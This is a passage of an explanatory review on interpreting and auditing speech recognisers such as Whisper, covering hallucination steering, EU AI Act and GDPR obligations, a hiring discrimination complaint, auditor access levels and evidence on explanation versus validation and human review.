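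Steering severely damages Chinese transcription. The researchers attribute this partly to the lack of Chinese in the SAE's training data, and inserting the SAE without steering did raise Chinese error rates. But steering three layers of Whisper Small without an SAE also raised the Chinese error rate on FLEURS from 22% to 62%. The shifted activations may carry information that Whisper needs for Mandarin. An English test would miss this damage. For example, *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* describes a Malay version of Whisper that matches Large v3 on the English LibriSpeech benchmark but has a character error rate of about 105% on the typical FLEURS language.

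Retraining did better than steering on the city-noise clips used in both studies. Calm-Whisper, the version with retrained attention heads, produced text for 15.51% of the clips and had a WER of 2.19% on "clean". With steering at the last layer, Whisper produced text for 30.68% of the clips and had a WER of 2.38%. With steering at two layers, the figures were 19.88% and 3.70%. The two studies counted differently, so the gap is approximate. Steering leaves Whisper's weights unchanged and can be switched off, but it requires training an SAE and running it with every recording.

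### What the filter count leaves out

The count includes every clip that passes the filter, whatever its text, so a single full stop counts as much as a false diagnosis. Koenecke and colleagues, by contrast, had people confirm invented phrases in transcripts of real speech. A test on noise clips does not show whether steering would remove the invented instructions about softened butter while keeping the spoken words about bread and peanut butter. About 1,100 of the 26,963 test clips are also labelled as containing speech, music or human sounds, so an empty transcript may not be the correct output for some of them.

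The measured hallucination rate can differ several-fold depending on what counts as a hallucination. On the same city-noise clips, Aparin and colleagues report a rate of 67.09% for unmodified Whisper Small, while *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* reports 12.33%. The lower figure counts only clips that still have text after the software discards everything with p above 0.6, regardless of the model's confidence. The rate also depends on whether punctuation counts. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* reports that Large v3 produced some output for all 42 clips of room tone, but words for only 61.9% of them.

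Steering could also lower the count without changing what the model writes. If it makes Whisper assign a lower probability to "thank you" and a higher one to silence, the filter discards the text. That helps a clinic whose software runs the filter. But *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* notes that vLLM, a common program for running models on servers, doesn't offer Whisper's thresholds, so the same steered model might still output "thank you" when run with vLLM.

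### Steering without an SAE

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* reduces hallucinations by changing the decoder, without an SAE. The method compares the decoder's activations on noise clips that produced text with those on noise clips that didn't, and finds the few directions that differ most. It then removes those directions:

h̃ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

The rows of B are the directions, each of length 1. For example, if the only direction is (0.6, 0.8), α = 1 and h = (1, 2), the component of h along that direction is 2.2, and subtracting it leaves (−0.32, 0.24). For Large v3, the best setting removed four directions in layer 28. A "gated" version first runs the model unmodified and removes the directions only if p is at least 0.05 on that run, which leaves most real speech unaffected.

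The comparison includes WhisperX, which uses a separate speech detector to remove silence and noise before Whisper receives the audio. The first column is an average over three collections of non-speech clips.

| Method, Whisper Large v3 | Non-speech clips with text | WER, "clean" | Real speech discarded, "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 47.2% | 4.06% | 0.04% |
| Directions always removed | 0.85% | 12.95% | 10.50% |
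| Directions removed when gated | 4.09% | 6.17% | 2.86% |
| WhisperX | 5.24% | 2.67% | 0% |

The speech detector comes within about a point of gated removal on noise and discards no real speech. WhisperX also divides recordings differently, which may account for some of its lower WER. For a clinic that only wants silence to produce an empty transcript, the speech detector is the better choice, and using it requires no knowledge of Whisper's activations. It is less likely to help with an invented sentence that follows real speech without a pause.

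### Whether steering shows understanding

Aparin and colleagues do not say what their ten features in Large v3 respond to. The classifier selected them because they predicted the filter's decision. They might represent engine noise, voice-like sound, or a state in which the decoder produces text with high confidence. Shifting features of any of these kinds could help a clip fail the filter, so the success of the shift doesn't show which kind they are.

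Steering can also lower the count by damaging the model. When the researchers applied the same method to the first layer of Whisper Small, only 0.89% of non-speech clips passed the filter, but the WER on "clean" speech was 124%. The modest WER after steering the last layer suggests that this did not cause damage on that scale. A better control would shift ten randomly chosen features by the same amounts, similar to Borodin and colleagues' control with random parameters.

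A feature's name should at least predict which new recordings activate it. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on a model that produces speech rather than transcripts. Names predicted activity on unseen examples with an AUC of 0.92 for features tied to text, 0.65 for features tied to sound, and 0.56, barely better than guessing, for features that respond to both. Most of the named sound features were therefore only loosely understood, although the researchers could describe examples such as laughter and stuttering.

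Other projects try to name features more reliably. *AR&D* (2026), which studies language models that take audio as input, selects the clips that most and least represent a feature before describing it. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies networks that compress audio and fits linear formulas from their features to pitch, loudness and timbre. These measured properties are easier to check than a caption. The method in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Parra, 2025) needs only raw audio, which would suit languages with few labelled recordings.

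A correct name for a feature may still leave out part of what the model uses. *From Black Box to Biomarker* (2025) applied an SAE to Whisper Small in a system that detects Parkinson's disease from speech. Acoustic measurements helped interpret the detector's behaviour but did not give strong predictions on their own. The researchers suggest that Whisper may be better at locating the relevant moments in speech, or may use information about language that acoustic measurements lack.

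An investigator could start by listening to the clips that activate one of the ten features in Large v3 and proposing a name, such as "steady engine noise". If the name is right, mixing engine noise into clean speech should increase the feature's activation, and shifting the feature should not change the transcripts of recordings without such noise. An SAE trained from a different random initialization should contain a matching feature. For a clinic, the most useful test would be to shift the feature on real speech that already makes Whisper invent a sentence.

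## Legal duties and the access that explanation needs

Researchers can shift features inside Whisper because OpenAI published its weights. A hospital that uses a closed service could do the same only if the vendor agreed or the law required the vendor to allow it. People who argue for explaining AI systems often cite the law. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out that people harmed by automated decisions in the European Union may have a right to an explanation. Such rights exist but mostly concern the decision, and it is much less clear that they extend to why a recogniser wrote a particular word.

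### When transcription counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that can make a system high-risk, including recruitment and promotion, marking students' work, assessing the reliability of evidence in criminal cases and examining asylum applications. Transcription by itself isn't on the list. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification depends on the purpose the provider specifies, so the same recogniser can be high-risk in one product and not in another.

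Software that transcribes a job interview and scores the candidate from the transcript has a listed purpose, as does software that marks an oral language exam. A dictation program that a recruiter uses to write letters does not. A tool that only transcribes police or asylum interviews is harder to classify.

The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts a system with a listed purpose from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. Transcription might meet two of them, as "a narrow procedural task" or as preparatory work for someone else's assessment. Recital 53, in the Act's preamble, gives speech processing as an example of preparatory work. A provider whose tool only transcribes asylum interviews could therefore make a reasonable case for the exemption.

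The recital's premise is that preparatory work has very little effect on the assessment that follows. That holds if the official can replay the recording, but is doubtful if the official reads only a transcript in which the recogniser has left out a "not".

The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates things such as their performance at work. A program that scores job candidates does this. The Commission's draft guidelines leave its developer little room to argue that the recogniser inside it is only a preparatory component. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the guidelines exempt only components that are genuinely separable and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose. A recogniser contributes to that purpose if a model scores its transcript.

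According to the datalawgy blog post *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a system marketed for broad use counts as intended for high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples promote such uses. A warning like OpenAI's advice against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts" might therefore be insufficient.

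The Commission published these guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes.

The high-risk duties aren't in force yet either. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed them. Addleshaw Goddard gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

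### What the Act asks for

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and limitations and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. "Where applicable", they must also describe any technical features that provide information to help explain its output.

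Reporting a recogniser's error rates by accent and explaining how to read its confidence scores would probably meet much of this. The article does not mention saliency maps, probes or access to weights. A provider could use such methods to comply, but the article does not appear to require them.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on it too readily, and override it. It mentions interpretation tools as one thing to take into account. A recruiter who sees only a score can't do much of this, but one who can click on a sentence and hear the recording can, even without any explanation of the network.

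Article 86 comes closest to the right that researchers have in mind. It covers most kinds of Annex III system. If a deployer uses such a system's output to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer might tell a rejected candidate that software transcribed the interview, a second model scored the transcript, and a low score for communication led to the rejection. The candidate would then know where to look for a mistake, but not why the recogniser misheard "fifteen", and the article doesn't clearly require the employer to explain that.

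Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, so it probably has little effect until that classification applies. For Annex III systems, that date is 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*.

Article 25 is less well known but more relevant to access. A company that builds a high-risk system with someone else's recogniser must agree in writing with the supplier on the information and "technical access" it needs to comply. An interview company could use this to ask for token probabilities, or for tests that only the supplier can run. The article lets the two companies decide how much access the supplier gives, and it exempts suppliers of many free, open-source components.

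The Omnibus also helps auditors compare error rates by ethnicity or disability. These comparisons require processing sensitive personal data, which European law restricts. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments widen the legal basis for using such data to detect bias.

### Data-protection rights

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the EU since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. When such a decision is allowed, people can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 also lets them ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

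Article 22 might apply to a European employer that simply follows interview scores, even if a recruiter formally makes the final decision. The word "solely" in the article seems to exclude most hiring software, and HireVue, which sells video interviews with optional AI scoring, says that a human recruiter always makes the final decision, according to Money Talks News' *It's a 'Paradox'*. But in 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

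In February 2025, in a case about a refused mobile phone contract, the court ruled that the company must give an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula is not enough, so providing all of a recogniser's weights would not be enough either. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

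For many transcription errors, the right to correct inaccurate data (Article 16 of the GDPR) may be more useful. The English patient whose record listed demyelination needed someone to correct the record. But to prove the record is wrong, a patient may need the recording or, as in that case, the original scan report.

### Medical notes and police reports

Rules for medical transcription depend largely on whether the product counts as a medical device. NHS England, which runs England's health service, said in April 2025 guidance that summarising with generative AI is likely to make a product a medical device. It did not consider this likely for plain transcription, which a qualified user can easily check. In either case, hospitals have to assess the clinical risks and clinicians have to review the output.

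US law does not count software as a medical device if it only provides administrative support, and it also excludes some software that stores or displays patient records without interpreting them. A tool that only transcribes seems to fit these exclusions, while one that suggests a diagnosis may not. Neither country's device rules depend on explaining why a recogniser chose a word.

Some American states regulate police reports drafted by AI. In Utah, the report must carry a disclaimer, and the officer must certify that it is accurate. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires a disclosure on the report and the officer's signature. It also requires police departments to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report, and to record who used the software and which video and audio it drew on.

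California's law protects some of the evidence that explanation needs, although it doesn't mention explanation. A defence lawyer can compare the draft with the final report and identify the footage the report was based on. An expert could then run a recogniser on that footage again. The lawyer would also need the intermediate transcript, but the department may not have kept it.

### The Intuit and HireVue complaint

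A hiring dispute in Colorado shows how little an applicant may know about the software that assessed them. In March 2025, the ACLU of Colorado and its partners filed a *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) against HireVue and Intuit with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The applicant, D.K., is a Pawnee woman who is Deaf and speaks English with a deaf accent.

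D.K. had worked five tax seasons at Intuit and earned annual bonuses. In 2024 she applied for promotion to seasonal manager and had to record answers to about a dozen video questions on HireVue's platform. She asked for human captioning to follow the questions. Intuit told her that the software had subtitles, but she couldn't find the option and relied on her browser's automatic captions. Intuit turned her down in August. She later received a feedback email advising her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

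According to the complaint, one system can transcribe the applicant's speech, another interprets the transcript, and a third uses the result to score the applicant against job competencies. A transcription error could therefore lower the final score. As evidence that errors were likely, the complaint cites research on other recognisers, including the 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues and a later study in which recognisers got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers.

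It also describes an earlier incident at Intuit, in D.K.'s first year, when software that rated how closely she followed a script on customer calls gave her a low score. She and her manager worked out that the software was failing to recognise some of her words. According to the complaint, her supervisors told her that nothing could be done to measure her more accurately, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat.

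Both companies reject the complaint. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive, a trade publication, that it rests on "an inaccurate assumption about the technology", because Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

If Friedman is right, no AI score from HireVue affected the outcome, and the allegations about speech recognition would largely fail, though the claim about captions would remain. It is unclear from his statements whether any other software transcribed the interview, or who wrote the feedback. D.K. inferred from the email's return address and generic wording that HireVue's software had produced it. She asked for her personnel file, but Intuit had provided only a few documents when the complaint was filed.

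Commentators have sometimes claimed more than the evidence supports. HRExaminer's *What's Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation?* describes the interview transcripts as "a mess", but the complaint contains no transcript, and its claim that one would have been inaccurate is only an inference.

There appears to be no public finding, settlement or lawsuit as of early October 2026, though the same HRExaminer article notes that agencies reveal little about the progress of their proceedings. The complaint's federal race claim may have become harder to win. It alleges disparate impact, meaning that a practice excludes one group more than others, whatever the intent. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC dismissed another worker's disparate-impact charge under a memorandum of September 2025. It is unknown whether the EEOC has done the same with D.K.'s race claim. Her disability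 claims and her claims under Colorado law have a different legal basis.

On 6 October 2026, the ACLU (2026) asked California's civil rights agency to investigate another vendor, Criteria. The complaint mainly concerns a test of emotional intelligence, but it also repeats the allegation that AI video interviews can work less well for people with accents.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

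The most useful evidence for D.K. would come from logs and transcripts, without any explanation method. The logs would show whether a recogniser or a scoring model processed her interview. If one did, an expert could compare the machine's transcript with a human one and calculate the WER for her own answers.

To test whether recognition errors affected the speaker's score, the expert could run the scoring model on both transcripts. Suppose it gave her 60 points for communication with the machine transcript and 75 with the human one. If the model always gave the same text the same score, this would be strong evidence that recognition errors had lowered her score by 15 points. If the score stayed at 60, the recogniser would be an unlikely cause of her result, although the scoring model might still penalise her phrasing. The expert needs to be able to run the scoring model for this test, but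 does not need to see its weights.

A saliency map could show which sounds led the recogniser to a wrong word. This might help HireVue fix the recogniser, but it adds little to D.K.'s case once the two scores are known.

### What each method needs

The methods in the table need very different access to the recogniser. Most also need the original recording.

| Method | Minimum access to the recogniser | What else it takes |
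|---|---|---|
| Error rates by group | Text output | Correct transcripts |
| Changing one property of a recording | Text output | Audio-editing software |
| X-ASR | Text output | About 100 runs per recording |
| NoRefER | Text output | A separate language model, but no audio |
| Flagging words with low confidence | Probabilities of the tokens written | A threshold tested on local recordings |
| SPES | Probabilities of all tokens | Control over the spectrogram and earlier tokens; about 22,000 runs |
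| Cross-attention maps | Attention weights | Nothing beyond a normal run |
| Probes | Activations | Labelled recordings |
| Naming sparse features | Activations | A trained sparse autoencoder |
| Logit lens | Activations and the matrix that scores tokens | Nothing beyond a normal run |
| Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation | Weights, or a service that does the calculation | One or more backward passes per token |
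| Patching, ablation and steering | Weights, or a service that changes activations during a run | Reference recordings or chosen features |
| Retraining attention heads | Weights | Training audio |

Casper and colleagues call access to outputs alone "black-box", access to some internal information "grey-box" and full access "white-box". They also describe "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which can provide information that the weights can't. For instance, an auditor who suspects that a recogniser fails on deaf accents could check how many deaf speakers its training recordings include.

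### Buying a closed service

A hospital whose vendor returns only text can use the first four methods in the table. It can measure error rates on recordings of its own patients, with suitable privacy safeguards, and submit the same file several times to see whether the text changes. It can also use X-ASR to find roughly which parts of a recording the transcript depends on. None of these methods can show whether an error occurred because the encoder confused two vowels or because the decoder was biased toward the more common word.

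An AI scribe that returns only a finished note allows even less, because the hospital can't check the recogniser and the summariser separately. Casper and colleagues list this inability to study components as one of the main weaknesses of black-box access.

The hospital could study an open model such as Whisper instead, but the results may not apply to its vendor's recogniser, even if the vendor built it by adapting Whisper. A more promising use of an open model is to search for difficult recordings. Casper and colleagues describe researchers who used the internals of open language models to design inputs that also defeated closed ones. Similarly, an auditor could use Whisper's gradients to find sounds that Whisper easily confuses, then send them to the closed service. Any errors in the service's transcripts would be real errors, whatever caused them inside the network.

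The hospital's best chance to get more access is through the purchase contract. The hospital could ask for the transcript alongside the note, a confidence score for each word, the score from a hallucination probe, the model's version number and notice before any update. Providing these would reveal little about the vendor's technology.

### Whether query access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits are too limited when the stakes are high. Auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs and may miss rare failures. A developer that knows the test can adjust the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault. Explanations based on queries can mislead, and they offer little guidance on repairs. A weak audit may do harm if it leads the public or regulators to trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

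They use flattery as an example of why it helps to look inside a model. If no classifier could predict from a language model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to the user's politics than any number of test conversations. The equivalent evidence for a speech recogniser would be activations with no trace of accent, but accent is part of the sound, and probes detect it easily in Whisper. Internal access is therefore more likely to show how a recogniser handles an accent than to rule out unequal treatment.

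White-box access doesn't guarantee a sound explanation either. Casper and colleagues criticise black-box methods for failing to identify causes reliably and present gradients as an additional tool. But gradient methods also have reliability problems on speech models. The stronger argument for access to weights is that it lets researchers patch activations and check what changes.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to queries. It argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and carries fewer risks than stronger access. Query results also show how the system behaves, which an interpretation of its weights may not. The paper also considers when auditors need more access. For speech recognition, that seems to depend on what the auditor is trying to find out. Koenecke and colleagues found a large racial gap using only text output. Access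 to weights would not have made that finding firmer, but it would have helped them test their view that the acoustic models caused the gap.

Vendors can object that opening their models risks a leak, which could give competitors their trade secrets and help people misuse the technology. Google, lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated and reply that an auditor can study a model without taking a copy. Auditors could use an interface that runs their tests on the vendor's servers, and might first develop those tests on a mock model. They could also work at the vendor's premises, as international nuclear inspectors work on site. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, both standard in financial auditing, would add legal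 protection.

These safeguards have gaps, some of which the paper acknowledges. Certain combinations of weights and activations could let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model, so the vendor would need a way to object to particular requests, and someone independent would need to rule on the objections. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still an open research problem. On-site visits are expensive, so a small hospital is unlikely to pay for one to investigate a single drug name.

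Regulators are better placed to do this. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, authorities can get the documentation and training data of a high-risk system, through remote access if necessary. They can demand source code only if they need it to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. The hospital has no such power. It could send the vendor a disputed recording and ask it to patch a chosen layer and return the new transcript. The weights would stay on the vendor's servers, but the hospital would have to trust that the vendor had run the test, unless an independent auditor checked.

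## Whether responsible deployment requires explanation

Giving outsiders access to a closed recogniser costs money and may put trade secrets at risk. Giving this access is easier to justify if deploying a recogniser responsibly requires explaining it, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

### The case for explanation

An average error rate does not show how harmful the errors are. A recogniser that gets 95% of words right may make most of its errors on words like "the", or it may make them on drug names. AI scribes have also recorded physical examinations that never took place. *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks of these scribes, notes that some studies report invented text at rates of only about 1% to 3%, but that even a small share of errors can seriously affect patients.

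A larger test set reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Madsen and colleagues argue that developers can rarely test a model in the full setting where people will use it. They also point out that fairness tests need a list of groups to compare, and that this list will probably be incomplete. A hospital might compare error rates by accent and age but never think to check patients who speak through an oxygen mask.

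Wu and colleagues applied this argument to speech recognition, but they left out the word "also" when quoting Madsen and colleagues' conclusion that "quality assessment should also be done through model explanations". The omission matters because the original conclusion was that explanations should supplement tests, not replace them.

Wu and colleagues also expect explanations to help developers fix faults and help hold someone accountable for a failure. Glazer and colleagues suggest that tracing errors to individual components may allow targeted repairs. An explanation might also give someone grounds to dispute a medical record or a police transcript.

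Ranjan and colleagues apply the argument to medical dictation and emergency response, where they say operators need to audit a model and detect how it fails. An emergency operator might want to know whether an urgent phrase came from the caller's speech or from background noise. They propose that a reviewer check critical words, such as names, numbers and medical terms, to see whether the saliency map highlights the moment the speaker said each one. They add that a map can highlight the right moment even if the model transcribed the word incorrectly.

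These arguments show that explanation could be useful, but not that it is necessary. Developers can sometimes fix a fault without knowing its cause. Calm-Whisper's retraining greatly reduced invented text on noise clips, although the explanation behind it was doubtful. Using a speech detector also reduces such text and requires no knowledge of the network. Like tests, explanations of single recordings cover only the recordings that someone thought to examine.

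Explanation has a clearer advantage when a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a network that read X-rays partly by using the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. The network could score well this way when tested on images from the same hospitals. Rudin, who generally opposes post-hoc explanation, acknowledges that explaining even a black box would have revealed the problem. Testing the network at hospitals with different equipment might also show that its accuracy drops, but not why.

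### Models that people can understand by design

Rudin argues mainly that high-stakes decisions need models that people can understand without a separate explanation. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If one explanation in ten is wrong and users can't tell which, they can't rely on any of them. She also shows that saliency maps leave out how a model uses the parts of an input they highlight. For a photograph of a husky, the map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

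Cynthia Rudin argues that many researchers don't try to build an understandable model because they wrongly assume it would be less accurate. She also argues that understanding a model can help its developers improve it. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It has more than 130 inputs, yet a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county.

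Rudin considers a ban on black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an understandable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations introducing a black box to report how accurate understandable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the ban more strictly, requiring anyone who deploys a black box to prove that no understandable model of similar accuracy exists.

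Rudin's evidence on accuracy is strongest for data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of arrests. The individual pressure readings that a speech recogniser receives have no such meaning. She accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, where individual inputs also lack meaning, but she believes that designers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy.

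No current recogniser appears to be both understandable by design and competitive in accuracy. The old hybrid systems were partly understandable, but the 74 open models that Srivastav and colleagues counted in March 2026 all used newer neural designs. *Articulation-Informed ASR* (2025) moves slightly towards Rudin's aim by adding information about how the mouth produces speech. In one example with only 10 hours of training data, this reduced the WER for a sentence from 40% to 26%. Phoneticians can check what the added information means, but the recogniser is still a neural network that nobody can interpret.

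Hospitals could keep using speech recognisers like Whisper under Rudin's original ban. The stricter version, which requires proof that no understandable alternative exists, could stop them because that proof may be impossible.

Rudin's objections apply less directly to transcripts than to predictions. A doctor can check a transcript by replaying the recording, whereas a judge can't yet check a prediction that a defendant will be arrested within two years. Her argument also assumes that explanations are simplified substitutes for the model, which is true of LIME's formula but not of every explanation. For example, if silencing a vowel changes the transcript from "fifty" to "fifteen", that is a fact about the recogniser itself, even if it explains only part of the error.

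### Validation in place of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods fail in ways that can mislead doctors making decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation, both on data like the developer's own and on data from elsewhere, as a more direct route to the goals people associate with explanation. They caution against requiring explainability for models in clinical use.

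One worry is that reading an explanation can leave people with the mistaken impression that they understand a model better. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding." According to *To explain or not to explain*, a review of decision support for doctors, clinicians may also mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

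Showing people how a model works can make its errors harder to catch. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of Ghassemi's views, describes an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see the model's formula than when it was a black box. This is also a problem for Rudin, because the formula was the model itself, not an approximation. Ghassemi concludes that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong. For speech recognition, that could mean telling a clinic that its recogniser makes twice as many errors on patients with aphasia.

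Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a test of seven saliency methods on chest X-rays, in which the maps located signs of disease less well than human experts. The test shows that doctors shouldn't use the maps to find disease, but it doesn't show that the maps misrepresent the network. If a network relied on the word "portable" printed on an X-ray, a faithful map would highlight that word and score badly.

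*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) answers critics by arguing that every technology has failure modes, and that people can still use it if they know how to counter them. For example, attacks that fool SHAP, a Shapley-value method, suggest that such methods should avoid inputs unlike the training data. This reply is reasonable for developers, who have time to recompute a map with different masks and baselines, but a doctor approving notes between appointments can't do that. Current practice may already reflect this difference. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey which found that organisations often use explanations only for internal troubleshooting.

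Validation is also limited, because it estimates how often a recogniser is wrong without identifying each error it makes in use. A hospital may learn from testing that its recogniser gets 2% of drug names wrong, but someone still has to find those errors in the transcripts.

### How well human review works

A third position is that simpler safeguards would prevent more harm than explanation. A hospital could keep the audio, have software mark doubtful words, require a person to review each note, and test error rates for different groups of patients.

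Human review removes many errors. *For the record* reports that review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, presumably measured as the share of notes with at least one such error. In *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, about 7.4% of words were wrong in notes from speech recognition, compared with 0.4% after professional transcription. Review also takes time, an average of 4.5 minutes per draft for clinicians in simulated appointments. Omissions were particularly hard to find because nothing on the page shows that words are missing.

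Reviewers may also accept the software's output, a tendency known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms, and rating mammograms is very different from checking a transcript, so the figures may not apply to scribes.

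Automation bias may get worse as recognisers improve. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* explains that people get worse at catching failures when automation is highly accurate. Training people about the bias and prompting them to verify have had little success, and some people miss an error even after looking at the information that reveals it. A junior doctor interviewed for *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* said of AI-written notes, "You need to go back and review everything before it can be used." The rule is sensible, but these findings suggest that many doctors won't manage to follow it for long.

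### Experiments on catching errors

No published experiment appears to test whether a saliency map, a probe or any other explanation of a recogniser's internal workings helps people catch errors in a transcript. The closest experiments concern confidence scores and speech translation.

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested confidence scores from nine recognisers on 90 English recordings. They flagged words using the best threshold for each transcript, which nobody could know in advance. Even so, the flags missed about half of the errors, and about half of the flagged words were correct. Omitted words have no score, so the figures exclude them, and a missing "not" would never be flagged.

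Thirty-six German speakers corrected Whisper transcripts while the audio played once. They reduced the word error rate by 47% without highlighting, 48% with moderate highlighting and 45% with heavy highlighting, so highlighting made no measurable difference. With moderate highlighting, participants were more likely to change highlighted errors than others, which suggests that highlighting influenced where they looked without increasing the number of errors they fixed.

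Kuhn and colleagues believe the flags also wouldn't help people who can work through a transcript at their own pace. Their experiment can't establish this, because participants couldn't replay the audio. Flags are likely to be most useful when people can use them to choose which few seconds to replay.

Nowrin and Vertanen (2024), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, tested a spoken warning instead. They had 48 people dictate short sentences, listen once to a synthetic voice reading the recognised text, and say whether the text contained an error.

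| How the software read the text | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Normal speed | 80% |
| Always slow | 76% |
| Slow only when confidence was low | 85% |
| Normal speed, with a beep when confidence was low | 79% |

The 85% is significantly higher than the 76% for slowing everything down, but not significantly higher than the 80% for normal speed. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that confidence scores help.

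Participants found only 49% of the errors and 2% of the inserted words, even though they had dictated the sentences themselves. This result is more worrying for anyone who relies on review, because most of Whisper's invented text consists of inserted words. A long invented sentence would be easier to notice than an extra word, but a doctor reading a note that evening would remember less clearly what people said.

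*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a test of explanation. Whisper translated French recordings into English, and 45 people decided which sentences to send to a professional translator so that a question-answering program would get the right answer. They earned points when the program answered correctly and lost points for each sentence they sent. One group of 15 saw only the translation and could play the audio, a second also saw Whisper's French transcription, and a third saw highlights on probable translation errors.

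Highlights improved accuracy, but people relied on them too much and learned less about when Whisper fails. The transcription improved that understanding the most. The groups were small, and Han and colleagues produced the highlights by comparing the translation with a correct English version, which no clinic would have. Less accurate highlights could do more harm, especially if people treated unmarked sentences as correct.

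The transcription helped because people could compare it with the audio and the English text, even though it isn't a faithful account of how Whisper translates. Whisper can translate directly from the sound, so the transcription is a second output from the same model, not a step in the translation. A doctor can similarly check an AI scribe's note against its transcript.

### A wrong drug name

Suppose a doctor tells a patient with itchy skin to take hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. The recogniser writes "hydralazine", a drug that lowers blood pressure, and the language model copies the name into the note. The doctor has a few minutes to approve the note and might have a saliency map, a confidence flag or the audio to help.

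A saliency map for "hydralazine" would probably highlight the moment when the doctor said "hydroxyzine", because the recogniser transcribed that sound as "hydralazine". The wrong name would then pass the check that Ranjan and colleagues propose. A map for the correct name might look almost the same, as with the husky and the flute, because the two names begin and end alike. A contrastive map could show which sounds favoured one name over the other, and this might help a developer choose new training recordings. But the doctor could request that map only after suspecting that the word should have been "hydroxyzine".

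If the recogniser gave the drug name a low confidence score, a flag could prompt the doctor to check it again. As a rough guide, Kuhn and colleagues' averages for Whisper imply that in a transcript with 60 wrong words, the flags would catch about 32 of them and also mark about 35 correct words. The rate for drug names may be quite different, because an unusual name might get a low score even when it is right, and a wrong name that fits the sentence could score highly. The flag also doesn't identify the correct drug.

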